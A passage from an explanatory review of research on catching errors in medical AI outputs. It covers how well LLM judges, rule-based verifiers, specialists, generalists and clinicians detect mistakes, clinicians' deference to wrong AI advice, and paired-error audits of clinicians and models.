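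Farrow and colleagues also tried a verifier that looked for outside evidence on each claim. They gave it 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals for mistakes, so some of those flags may have been correct.

Judges that look directly for errors vary widely in how many they catch. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with experts on German hospital texts. Hospitals can run all six on their own computers, which matters in Europe because privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. In letters to cancer patients, the judges' sensitivity to harmful errors ranged from 13% to 90%, and a model adapted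 for medicine scored lowest. The most sensitive judge missed 10% of the errors that an expert had marked as major or critical (interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity was 62%.

The judges' preferences also differed from the experts'. When Pakull and colleagues compared discharge summaries written by people and by a model, experts chose the model's summary 7.4% of the time and the judge chose it 33.7% of the time. On summaries of clinical reports, the judge usually rated accuracy higher than the experts did. Scores can also depend on the rating scale. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that rated the completeness of one summary 6 out of 7 and then 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults both times.

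Other results are more favourable. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers to simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Four radiologists determined the correct grades for 1,200 of the answers. Gemini had given full marks to only two answers that contained a clinically significant error, a critical miss rate of 0.17% that the paper calls "negligible".

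Only five of the 1,200 answers contained such an error, however, and the judge missed two of them. Five cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity. The table compares its performance on all faulty answers, including ambiguous and incomplete ones, with that of the Mayo Clinic judge. Some figures are calculated from the published counts.

| | Collaco and colleagues | Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
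| Answers that were faulty | 357 of 1,285 (28%) | 34 of 1,200 (2.8%) |
| Faulty answers that the judge passed | 35 (10%) | 12 (35%) |
| Sound answers that the judge flagged | 50 (5%) | 99 (8%) |
| Flags that were correct | 87% | 18% |
| Faulty answers among those passed | 3.8% | 1.1% |

The two judges raised false alarms at similar rates, but 87% of the flags were correct in one study and only 18% in the other. Most of that difference, and most of the difference in the last row, comes from how many answers were faulty to begin with. The radiology judge missed a larger share of the faulty answers, but fewer remained among those it passed because it started with so few.

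The radiology figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because in 65 disputed cases the radiologists read its reasons before they settled on the correct grade. They agreed with it about nine times out of ten. Some of their changes were justified, though. One answer told the patient that there were no serious fractures, although the report described four broken ribs. Two of the three radiologists had first given it full marks, and all three changed their grade to the lowest after reading the judge's explanation. A judge can therefore find errors that experts overlook, even if it is not reliable enough to replace them.

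### Consistent with the evidence, but wrong

Some checks are exact because they don't rely on a language model's judgement. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova, 2026) presents one for software that uses MRI scans of brain tumours to predict a genetic feature that affects how well the tumour responds to chemotherapy. The software explains its prediction by citing measurements from the scan. Each measurement has its own record, and the checker compares every detail of a claim, such as the patient, the type of scan and the region of the tumour, with that record.

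The researchers tested the checker on 6,620 claims, inserting one to three errors into three-quarters of them. It identified every error and raised no false alarms. They then made the tumour predictions progressively worse, until the predictions were no better than chance, and the checker still made no mistakes.

A perfect score here means only that the claims match the records. The software's prediction was wrong for 150 of the 331 real patients tested, and the checker was just as exact for those patients as for the rest. One patient's tumour had the genetic feature, but the software gave it a probability of only 29%. The explanation could cite correct measurements and pass the check even though the prediction pointed towards the wrong treatment. Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova state explicitly that their checker tests faithfulness to the evidence and not biological truth.

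The perfect score is also limited to nine types of error that the rules were designed to detect, in claims that were already in a structured form. GPT-5.6 Sol converted 72 claims from ordinary sentences into that form without a mistake, but the researchers had written those sentences to a regular pattern, and doctors' notes are much less regular.

### The errors that get through

In the cardiology study, only 6 of the 59 distinct errors were outright inventions, which credited a guideline with something it did not contain. More often, the model stayed close to what the guideline said but gave a wrong threshold, dose or other number (25 errors) or changed the strength or direction of a recommendation (14 errors). The five errors that the internist found among the accepted claims were also close to what the guideline said.

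Near misses are hard to catch because the wrong claim looks almost identical to the passage that refutes it. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, wrong doses and thresholds were also among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that these errors could change a patient's care. Better software may solve much of this problem. Masimov and colleagues believe a simple program that compared numbers and phrases such as "should be considered" would have caught four of the five missed errors, but they have not built one.

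A verifier can check only the statements in an answer, so it misses omissions. A judge that is also given the patient's question can look for gaps, but it may not reliably identify which ones matter. Half of the Mayo Clinic judge's 50 false alarms flagged an answer as incomplete or too general when the physicians had found it acceptable.

A verifier also repeats the errors in its source. If a hospital's library contains an outdated guideline, the verifier may reject an up-to-date answer, and an automatic rewriter may then replace that answer with obsolete advice.

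The most difficult errors arise when a model applies general knowledge to a particular patient. Most of the cardiology questions described a patient, but the pipeline automatically labelled claims about that patient as unverifiable because a guideline cannot confirm them. An answer could state every rule correctly, apply the wrong one and reach the doctor without being flagged. The clinical reasoning failures in Wu and colleagues' study got past the automated rules in much the same way.

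## Which of the remaining errors take a specialist to find?

An emergency physician found five potentially harmful outputs among 30 that Wu and colleagues' automated rules had passed. Nobody else read those outputs, so we can't tell whether finding the five required an emergency physician. A nurse, a family doctor or a newer model might have found the same five, or fewer.

A reader can miss an error for lack of evidence or knowledge. A heart specialist who has only the finished note cannot tell that the patient said something different. A patient who has every test result may not know that one of them calls for urgent treatment. The table sorts errors by what a reader needs in order to notice them.

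| Error | What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the record | The record, and patience | "No fever" in the note of a patient who described one |
| Wrong threshold, dose or grade | Training in the field | A poisoning graded one step too severe |
| Omission | Knowledge of what should be there | No mention of abnormal findings from an abdominal examination |
| Correct diagnosis, unsafe care | The whole course of care, and the training to judge it | No urgent heart drug in the first day's plan |
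| Fact known only from the patient | Presence at the consultation | An instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, contrary to the doctor's plan |

Researchers have mostly sorted these errors by kind or severity, not by who could have noticed them, so the middle column is an inference from the examples.

### Errors that anyone with the evidence could notice

Anyone who has the transcript of a consultation can see when "no fever" in a note contradicts it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4, a 2023 model, made unsupported statements. In each of 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, the model wrote notes on 25 primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

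Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, with no support in the transcript. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, and even then they depended heavily on the prompt. In 25 notes, one rewritten prompt reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1, whereas telling the model to list the facts before writing the note raised them from 4 to 25.

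Doctors did the checking, but much of it was comparing one text with another, which may not need a doctor. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges, describes an experiment by Brake and Schaaf in which three medical experts and two non-experts looked for contradictions in 40 notes. Llama-2-70B, another model from 2023, did the same task. Its agreement with the human reviewers, corrected for chance, was a perfect 1.00 for contradictions about the patient's sex and 0.79 for age, but only 0.32 for body parts.

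The review also covers VeriFact, software that compares each statement in a hospital summary with the patient's record. Its verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts on about 90% of statements, at least as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements, more than seven minutes per statement. However, VeriFact often labelled statements by human doctors as unsupported because the doctors knew things that nobody had entered in the record.

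The same gap can hide an AI system's mistakes from everyone who was not in the room. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to review AI drafts of notes about their own patients. The physicians used an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and usually reviewed a note on the day of the visit. This was the pilot that found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of notes.

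The metformin instruction in the table was one of these errors. Another note told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. A diabetes specialist who read the metformin note later would probably see nothing odd, since metformin is common and patients often stay on the same dose. The physician who had seen the patient could spot the mistake without specialist training. Family doctors and internists reviewed 83% of the notes, so the pilot is mostly evidence of what generalists can find in notes from visits they attended.

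Only one physician judged each note and decided how serious its errors were. If the scribe left out a detail that the physician had also forgotten, the physician would not have counted it as an error. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most reviewed fewer notes than the researchers had requested, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 5.3%.

### Charts that take training to read

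Sometimes the evidence is available but most people cannot interpret it. An audiogram, for example, shows the quietest sound a person can hear at each pitch. Misreading one by 5 to 10 decibels can change the category of hearing loss and the treatment.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) gave 67 textbook cases to four leading models of August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each patient's history as text and the audiograms and other test results as images, then had to interpret the results, make a diagnosis and recommend care. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, counted critical errors, which included confusing the patient's left and right ears, inventing a test result and misjudging the hearing loss by at least two grades of severity.

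| Task | Answers with a critical error |
|---|---|
| Interpret the test results | 95 of 268 (35.4%) |
| Diagnose | 10 of 268 (3.7%) |
| Recommend care | 0 of 268 |

The models could therefore misread a chart and still recommend something sensible, perhaps because a hearing aid, a referral or a follow-up visit suits many kinds of hearing loss. None of the 268 recommendations met the study's definition of dangerous, but the true rate could still be about 1%. The result also depends on the judge detecting danger reliably. In a separate check of 50 answers of all three kinds, the judge detected only 3 of the 12 critical errors that audiologists had confirmed.

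The 35.4% figure comes from the same judge, which had a written reference answer but not the images. Two audiologists therefore regraded 80 of the interpretations with the images. They confirmed only 19 of the judge's 53 flags and found 7 errors it had missed. After adjustment for how the researchers had picked the sample, the audiologists' estimates of the overall rate were 28.3% and 33.6%, close to the judge's. The judge's false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out in the total, but it often misidentified which answers were wrong.

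These two audiologists agreed on 77 of the 80 answers. Experts agreed less on the separate sample of 50 answers, where two audiologists each found a critical error in 18%, while a third, who applied the definition of a fabricated result more literally, found one in 56%.

Li and colleagues also had two audiologists answer the questions for 16 cases, chosen because the models had done badly on them. The audiologists made a critical error in 1 of 32 interpretations, compared with 52 of 64 for the models. This is good evidence that the charts were readable and that the models lacked a skill that specialists have. The comparison doesn't show how many of the models' errors a family doctor would have noticed, because no family doctor took part.

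### Noticing what is missing

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reader with the source documents can list everything a summary leaves out, but most of those details will be unimportant. Picking out the few that matter takes clinical knowledge.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied records of acute poisoning at a hospital in China. When a patient is admitted, a senior physician writes a record that sets out the diagnosis and the direction of treatment. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 the earlier notes on 256 patients and had each model write this record. Three senior emergency physicians then compared the models' records with the hospital's own, without knowing who or what had written them. They counted a record as high-harm if its errors could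 cause permanent injury or worse.

| Writer | Errors per record | Omissions per record | High-harm records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.56 | 1.62 | 8 (3.1%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 1.45 | 5 (2.0%) |
| Physicians | 1.38 | 0.68 | 2 (0.8%) |

Omissions account for most of the gap between the models and the physicians. Both models left out changes in vital signs and abnormal findings from abdominal examinations. The models invented facts about as often as the physicians did, roughly once for every four records.

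The counts of high-harm records (eight, five and two) are too small to establish either that the models were more dangerous or that they were equally safe. Zhu and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, reporting a 2% probability that chance alone would produce one this large, but recalculating from their counts gives about 16%.

Finding some of the models' other errors also required knowledge of the field. DeepSeek rated several poisonings one point too high on a standard severity score, and GPT-5.1 ordered a lower level of nursing than a critically ill patient required. The physicians' typical mistakes, such as writing "pericardial effusion" for "pleural effusion" or grams for milligrams, were easier for an outsider to understand. DeepSeek's records earned the highest average score for overall quality, slightly above the physicians', even though they contained nearly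 twice as many errors. A hospital could not detect those extra errors from the quality score alone.

It is unclear whether omissions or false statements do more harm. In the GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Taylor and colleagues found the opposite balance, with serious hallucinations in 9 notes and serious omissions in 7. Their physicians may have missed some omissions because they worked largely from memory and had no transcript.

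### The right diagnosis by an unsafe route

A reviewer who reads one document at a time can miss an error that only becomes apparent over several days. For example, a patient may leave hospital with the correct diagnosis after going a day without an urgent drug. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, looked for such failures by replaying 300 cases step by step. At each step, an AI system received only the results available by then and had to give a working diagnosis, recommend tests and treatment, and decide whether the patient should stay, move or go home. None of this advice affected a real patient.

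People with clinical backgrounds then scored the decisions in a sample of 300 complete runs. Three of them scored each decision independently, and a senior physician ruled on the decision when their scores were far apart. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it carried a credible risk of clinically significant harm, such as a delay in treatment that lets the patient deteriorate. The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

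| Cases | Decision points per case | Runs with a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 heart patients at a Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% | 43–67% |
| 96 heart patients at a US hospital | 5.8 | 76.2% | 60–88% |
| 108 teaching cases from several specialties | 2.7 | 39.6% | 26–55% |

Longer cases offer more chances to make a mistake, which may explain part of the variation. The systems tested also differed, with the two largest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running only on the Chinese cases. This was partly because data rules prohibited sending the US records to models hosted by outside companies.

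GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis for 91.6% of the Chinese patients, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision, so about 59% of all its runs were both right and safe. Across all the systems, the most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%). Potentially unsafe decisions were slightly more common at the last decision before discharge (29%) than at admission (23%).

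To notice that a drug is missing on the first day, a reviewer must know which drugs that day's results warranted. Unlike a doctor on the ward, the raters in this study knew each patient's final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but hindsight may still have made some omissions look more obvious than they were.

The raters also disagreed about harm. In a pilot, all ten scored the same 50 errors, and their chance-corrected agreement on which were potentially unsafe was only 0.16. An LLM judge's agreement with the final physician-based labels was little better, at 0.21. The judge labelled 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the final labels. The 55.2% in the table therefore depends on this group of clinicians' threshold for harm, and another group might have produced a very different figure.

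Clinical knowledge also matters after an error has been found. Chen and colleagues returned to the first error in 150 runs and let the system continue with different feedback. The system fixed the error 24.8% of the time when the feedback was only a rejection and a request for another decision, and 73.6% of the time when it included an explanation of the problem and the right action. A reviewer who senses that something is wrong but can't say what may therefore achieve little.

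A new and unrelated unsafe problem appeared within two decision points of an explained correction in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection. One possible reason is that the system kept following the correction after new results had made it out of date. If so, a reviewer who corrects a plan would need to check it again when new results arrive.

### Does it really take a specialist?

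Much of this research recruited only experts, so it shows that they can find these errors but not that other people would miss them. Wang and Wang, for example, describe a test of AI-written rehabilitation summaries in which 9 of the 11 sampled had at least one error that a therapist needed to verify. A hospital cannot tell from that figure whether a nurse with the same records would also have found the errors.

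Few studies compare specialists, generalists and software on the same errors. More often, researchers compare software with a single group of clinicians, and the software sometimes finds things the clinicians missed. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge based on GPT-4o that flagged non-asthma drugs in an answer about asthma after a human reviewer had overlooked them. Wang and Wang cite a study of hospital quality reports in which a language model and human reviewers extracted the same information from patients' records. The model and the reviewers disagreed ten times, and the reviewers were wrong in four of those cases.

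Software can also find errors that seem to require a specialist. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, used two models to check 28 German-language cancer guidelines that specialists had recently updated. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, and OpenAI's o4-mini reviewed the list. This check found a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in a type of leukaemia. The faulty formula could place a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and change the first treatment. The check also found incorrect definitions of cancer stages and an outdated statement about a drug's approval.

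These were errors in human writing, and models may be worse at finding the kinds of errors that models make. Knauer and colleagues did not have experts search the guidelines from scratch, so nobody knows how many errors the software missed. When the models were not told to look for errors, they tended to repeat them. For instance, they copied an invalid trial number from a published paper while drafting a guideline update.

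The researchers still had to check every flag by hand, but this took only 10 to 15 minutes per guideline. Confirming a suspected error is often much quicker than finding it. A specialist might therefore be essential for deciding whether the Sokal formula is wrong, but not for the search that flagged it.

Software is less reliable at judging omissions and harm. Genovese and colleagues report a test by Diekmann and colleagues in which five LLM judges assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched clinicians' verdicts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm. The judges were open models, such as Llama 3, that are now well behind the best, so these gaps may have narrowed.

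A fair test of whether specialists are needed would give specialists, generalists and a current model the same records and the same mix of faulty and sound outputs. It would count the errors each found and the sound outputs each rejected. This would be fairly easy to do with audiograms, because two audiologists can usually agree on what the chart shows. It would be much harder with treatment decisions, because the people setting the reference standard would first have to agree on which decisions were unsafe.

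## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to review?

Clinicians may miss errors that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Researchers measure this by giving clinicians AI outputs that contain mistakes and counting how many they correct. The share corrected ranges from about one in six to more than four in five, depending largely on the kind of error and the clinician's experience.

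### Errors in drafts and answers

The lowest detection rate comes from junior clinicians. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. The clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information from GPT-4o and detected 15.8% of its hallucinations. The group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and about 13% of the clinicians found no hallucinations. At a 15.8% detection rate, 84 errors would have reached patients in the worked example of 10,000 drafts, instead of 40.

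The kind of error made a large difference in a trial at a children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled by staff from a template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). The combined rate of 55% (24 of 44 errors) describes neither kind well. With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could be anywhere from 60% to 95% for unsupported statements and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap.

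A doctor who has just treated a child is likely to notice a procedure in the draft that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot, because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term and may fit the sentence. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they had evidently read most of them, but even heavy editing doesn't prove that a reviewer has found the errors.

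None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential, so most of the errors the doctors missed were probably minor. However, finding none in the 58 AI-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of serious discrepancies of up to about 6%.

Clinicians can correct some drafts very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition software often produces words that make no sense in context, so its mistakes are easier to see than those of a fluent language model. In a simulation the review also cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

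More experienced clinicians may catch more errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that six physicians tested AI drafts of emergency discharge notes, and all but the least experienced deleted a splint and dressing that the model had invented. That is a single error and six readers, but a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found a similar pattern. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries. The senior doctors who read the notes afterwards flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

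Some errors survive because nobody reads the passage that contains them. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had encountered errors before checked more. The survey does not show whether clinicians who left content unchecked were complacent or were sensibly concentrating on the riskiest passages and skimming the rest.

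### An AI that gets steadily worse

Reviewers also need to notice when a reliable system becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using recordings of heart sounds. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 of them were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation.

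The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

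Half of the participants had to record their own verdict before they saw the AI's. These first verdicts did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the verdicts participants gave with the AI's help. Some participants must have judged a recording correctly and then changed their minds after seeing the AI's verdict.

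Some of this deference was reasonable given what participants had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the physician should expect the AI to be right in about 86% of the cases on which they disagree, and so should usually defer to it. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, it will be right in only about 27% of disagreements, and the physician should usually keep their own answer.

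The physician could detect the drop by noticing more disagreements with the AI, which in this example would rise from about two cases in ten to more than four, or to eight if the AI were always wrong. Few participants seem to have concluded that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned it, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own verdicts by the third block, but trust in the AI did not fall clearly until the fourth.

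Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such a failure than doctors treating patients under time pressure. Software can track the AI's outputs, or its disagreements with doctors, across thousands of cases, while each doctor sees only a few.

Because the experiment had a fixed order and a steep decline, it cannot show whether participants would have noticed a slower or intermittent fault. It also cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would expect. A reviewer who meets one error in fifty outputs may be less alert, so laboratory results may be too optimistic. But a doctor on a ward can examine the patient or order another test, which the participants could not do.

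### Novices, experts and wrong advice

Doctors accepted wrong computer diagnoses long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

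In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which reports a similar test on AI agents.

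*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey with written descriptions of scans. ChatGPT generated the 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had a correct and an incorrect version of an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw only one version. The table gives the radiologists' share of correct BI-RADS ratings and the residents' share of correct management decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy.

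| Readers | Material | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1–3 | Written reports | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | Written reports | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience protected the senior residents almost completely, yet very experienced radiologists lost nearly 37 points. The material they reviewed may explain much of the difference. The residents read written reports, and anyone who knows what spiky edges mean can see that a mass described that way conflicts with a low estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. A radiologist who reads a mammogram has to find the contradictory evidence in the image and judge how suspicious it looks. Expertise therefore seems to protect best when the evidence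 against the AI is plain.

The senior residents' confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale when its estimate was wrong, whereas the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3. In malignant cases, the junior residents chose the right management 23 times out of 25 when the estimate was right, but only 12 times out of 25 when it was wrong. Each group had only ten residents, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. In the heart-sound study, experience made no clear difference.

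Comparing clinicians' accuracy with correct and incorrect AI advice can exaggerate the harm done by incorrect advice, because correct advice may raise accuracy above what it would be without AI. An unaided comparison group shows how much of the gap is harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included one in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. For these novices, the harm from misleading explanations probably accounted for most of the gap.

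The computer may not be the main cause of the deference. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. A hospital might see similar mistakes if it replaced the AI with a fallible colleague.

Specialists who work closer to their normal practice often resist wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, their estimate crossed an important 25% threshold after the advice, correcting a wrong estimate 29 times and abandoning a right one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the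 AI was right, so the rate among wrong recommendations must be higher. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon right estimates more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and 12 of those readings (10%) met the trial's definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because the definition excludes readings in which the pathologist was equally wrong with and without the AI, even though the patient still received the wrong diagnosis.

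Evidence from routine care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation, which suggests the doctors were not copying its assessments. The comparison covered all the notes, so it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Rejecting advice that was right

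Reviewers can also make the opposite error and overrule a correct output. In the first block of the heart-sound study, a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%. The actual average was 81%, so participants must have overruled more right recommendations than wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%.

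*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to examine this problem, which took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. Half of the officers, chosen at random, used a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

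A panel of six experienced family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged that 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses to the alerts (71.6%) were not clinically justified.

The 71.6% figure refers to the officers' decisions to follow or ignore an alert, so it does not mean that they treated seven in ten patients badly. The sample also included only consultations in which the model had raised a critical concern, and these were probably harder or worse documented than most.

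In many of the 716 unjustified responses, the officer followed part of the alert's advice rather than ignoring it. For example, an officer might order the test that an alert recommends but still prescribe the antibiotic it advises against. Officers followed the alert fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if the panel had judged every case of full adherence or refusal unjustified, that would account for only 427 of the 716, so at least 289 must have involved partial adherence. The true number is probably much higher, since the panel would have had little reason to object when an officer fully followed safe advice.

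The panel's verdicts may also be biased, because its members had to consider the AI's advice to judge the officer's response and could have anchored on it as a clinician might. There was also no clear sign that the officers' choices harmed patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Fuller use of the advice might have produced a clearer benefit, but this trial could not test that.

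A hospital needs to count both the errors its reviewers catch and the correct AI outputs they reject, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but make the AI useless.

### When the clinician and the model make the same mistakes

Even an attentive reviewer adds little if the reviewer and the model get the same cases wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases that a clinician and a model have diagnosed separately.

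| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In the example, the clinician is wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%). Both are wrong in 15, a double-fault rate of 1.5%, which is 2.1 times the rate expected from independent errors.

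The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases but in 20% of those the model gets wrong (15 of 75), which are the cases where the hospital needs the clinician's help. A standard correlation coefficient would make this overlap in errors look small. It is only 0.10 here, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always fail together.

Two readers can tend to get the same cases wrong without influencing each other, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two readers each get half of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones wrong. Each has an overall error rate of 9.5%. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both will be wrong in 2.7% of cases, three times the 0.9% expected if their mistakes were independent across all cases.

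Two independent checks can fail on the same cases, a problem software engineers encountered in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. In breast screening, tumours that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Clinicians and AI may still share fewer errors than two AI models do. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and LLMs on 2,133 written cases and found that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

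In a paired-error audit, a hospital records the clinician's diagnosis and plan for cases from its own practice before anyone sees the model's answer. It runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, scores the clinician and the model against a reference standard, and fills in the four cells of the table. Amoei and colleagues recommend then repeating the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers. A clinician could catch the model's errors in the 60 cases where only the model is wrong, but a clinician who defers to the model may adopt them instead.

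The hospital must also decide how much overlap to accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest refusing a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, which puts the limit at about 0.86% here. The example's rate of 1.5% just fails, because its interval of 0.9% to 2.5% starts slightly above that limit. Amoei and colleagues also suggest a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

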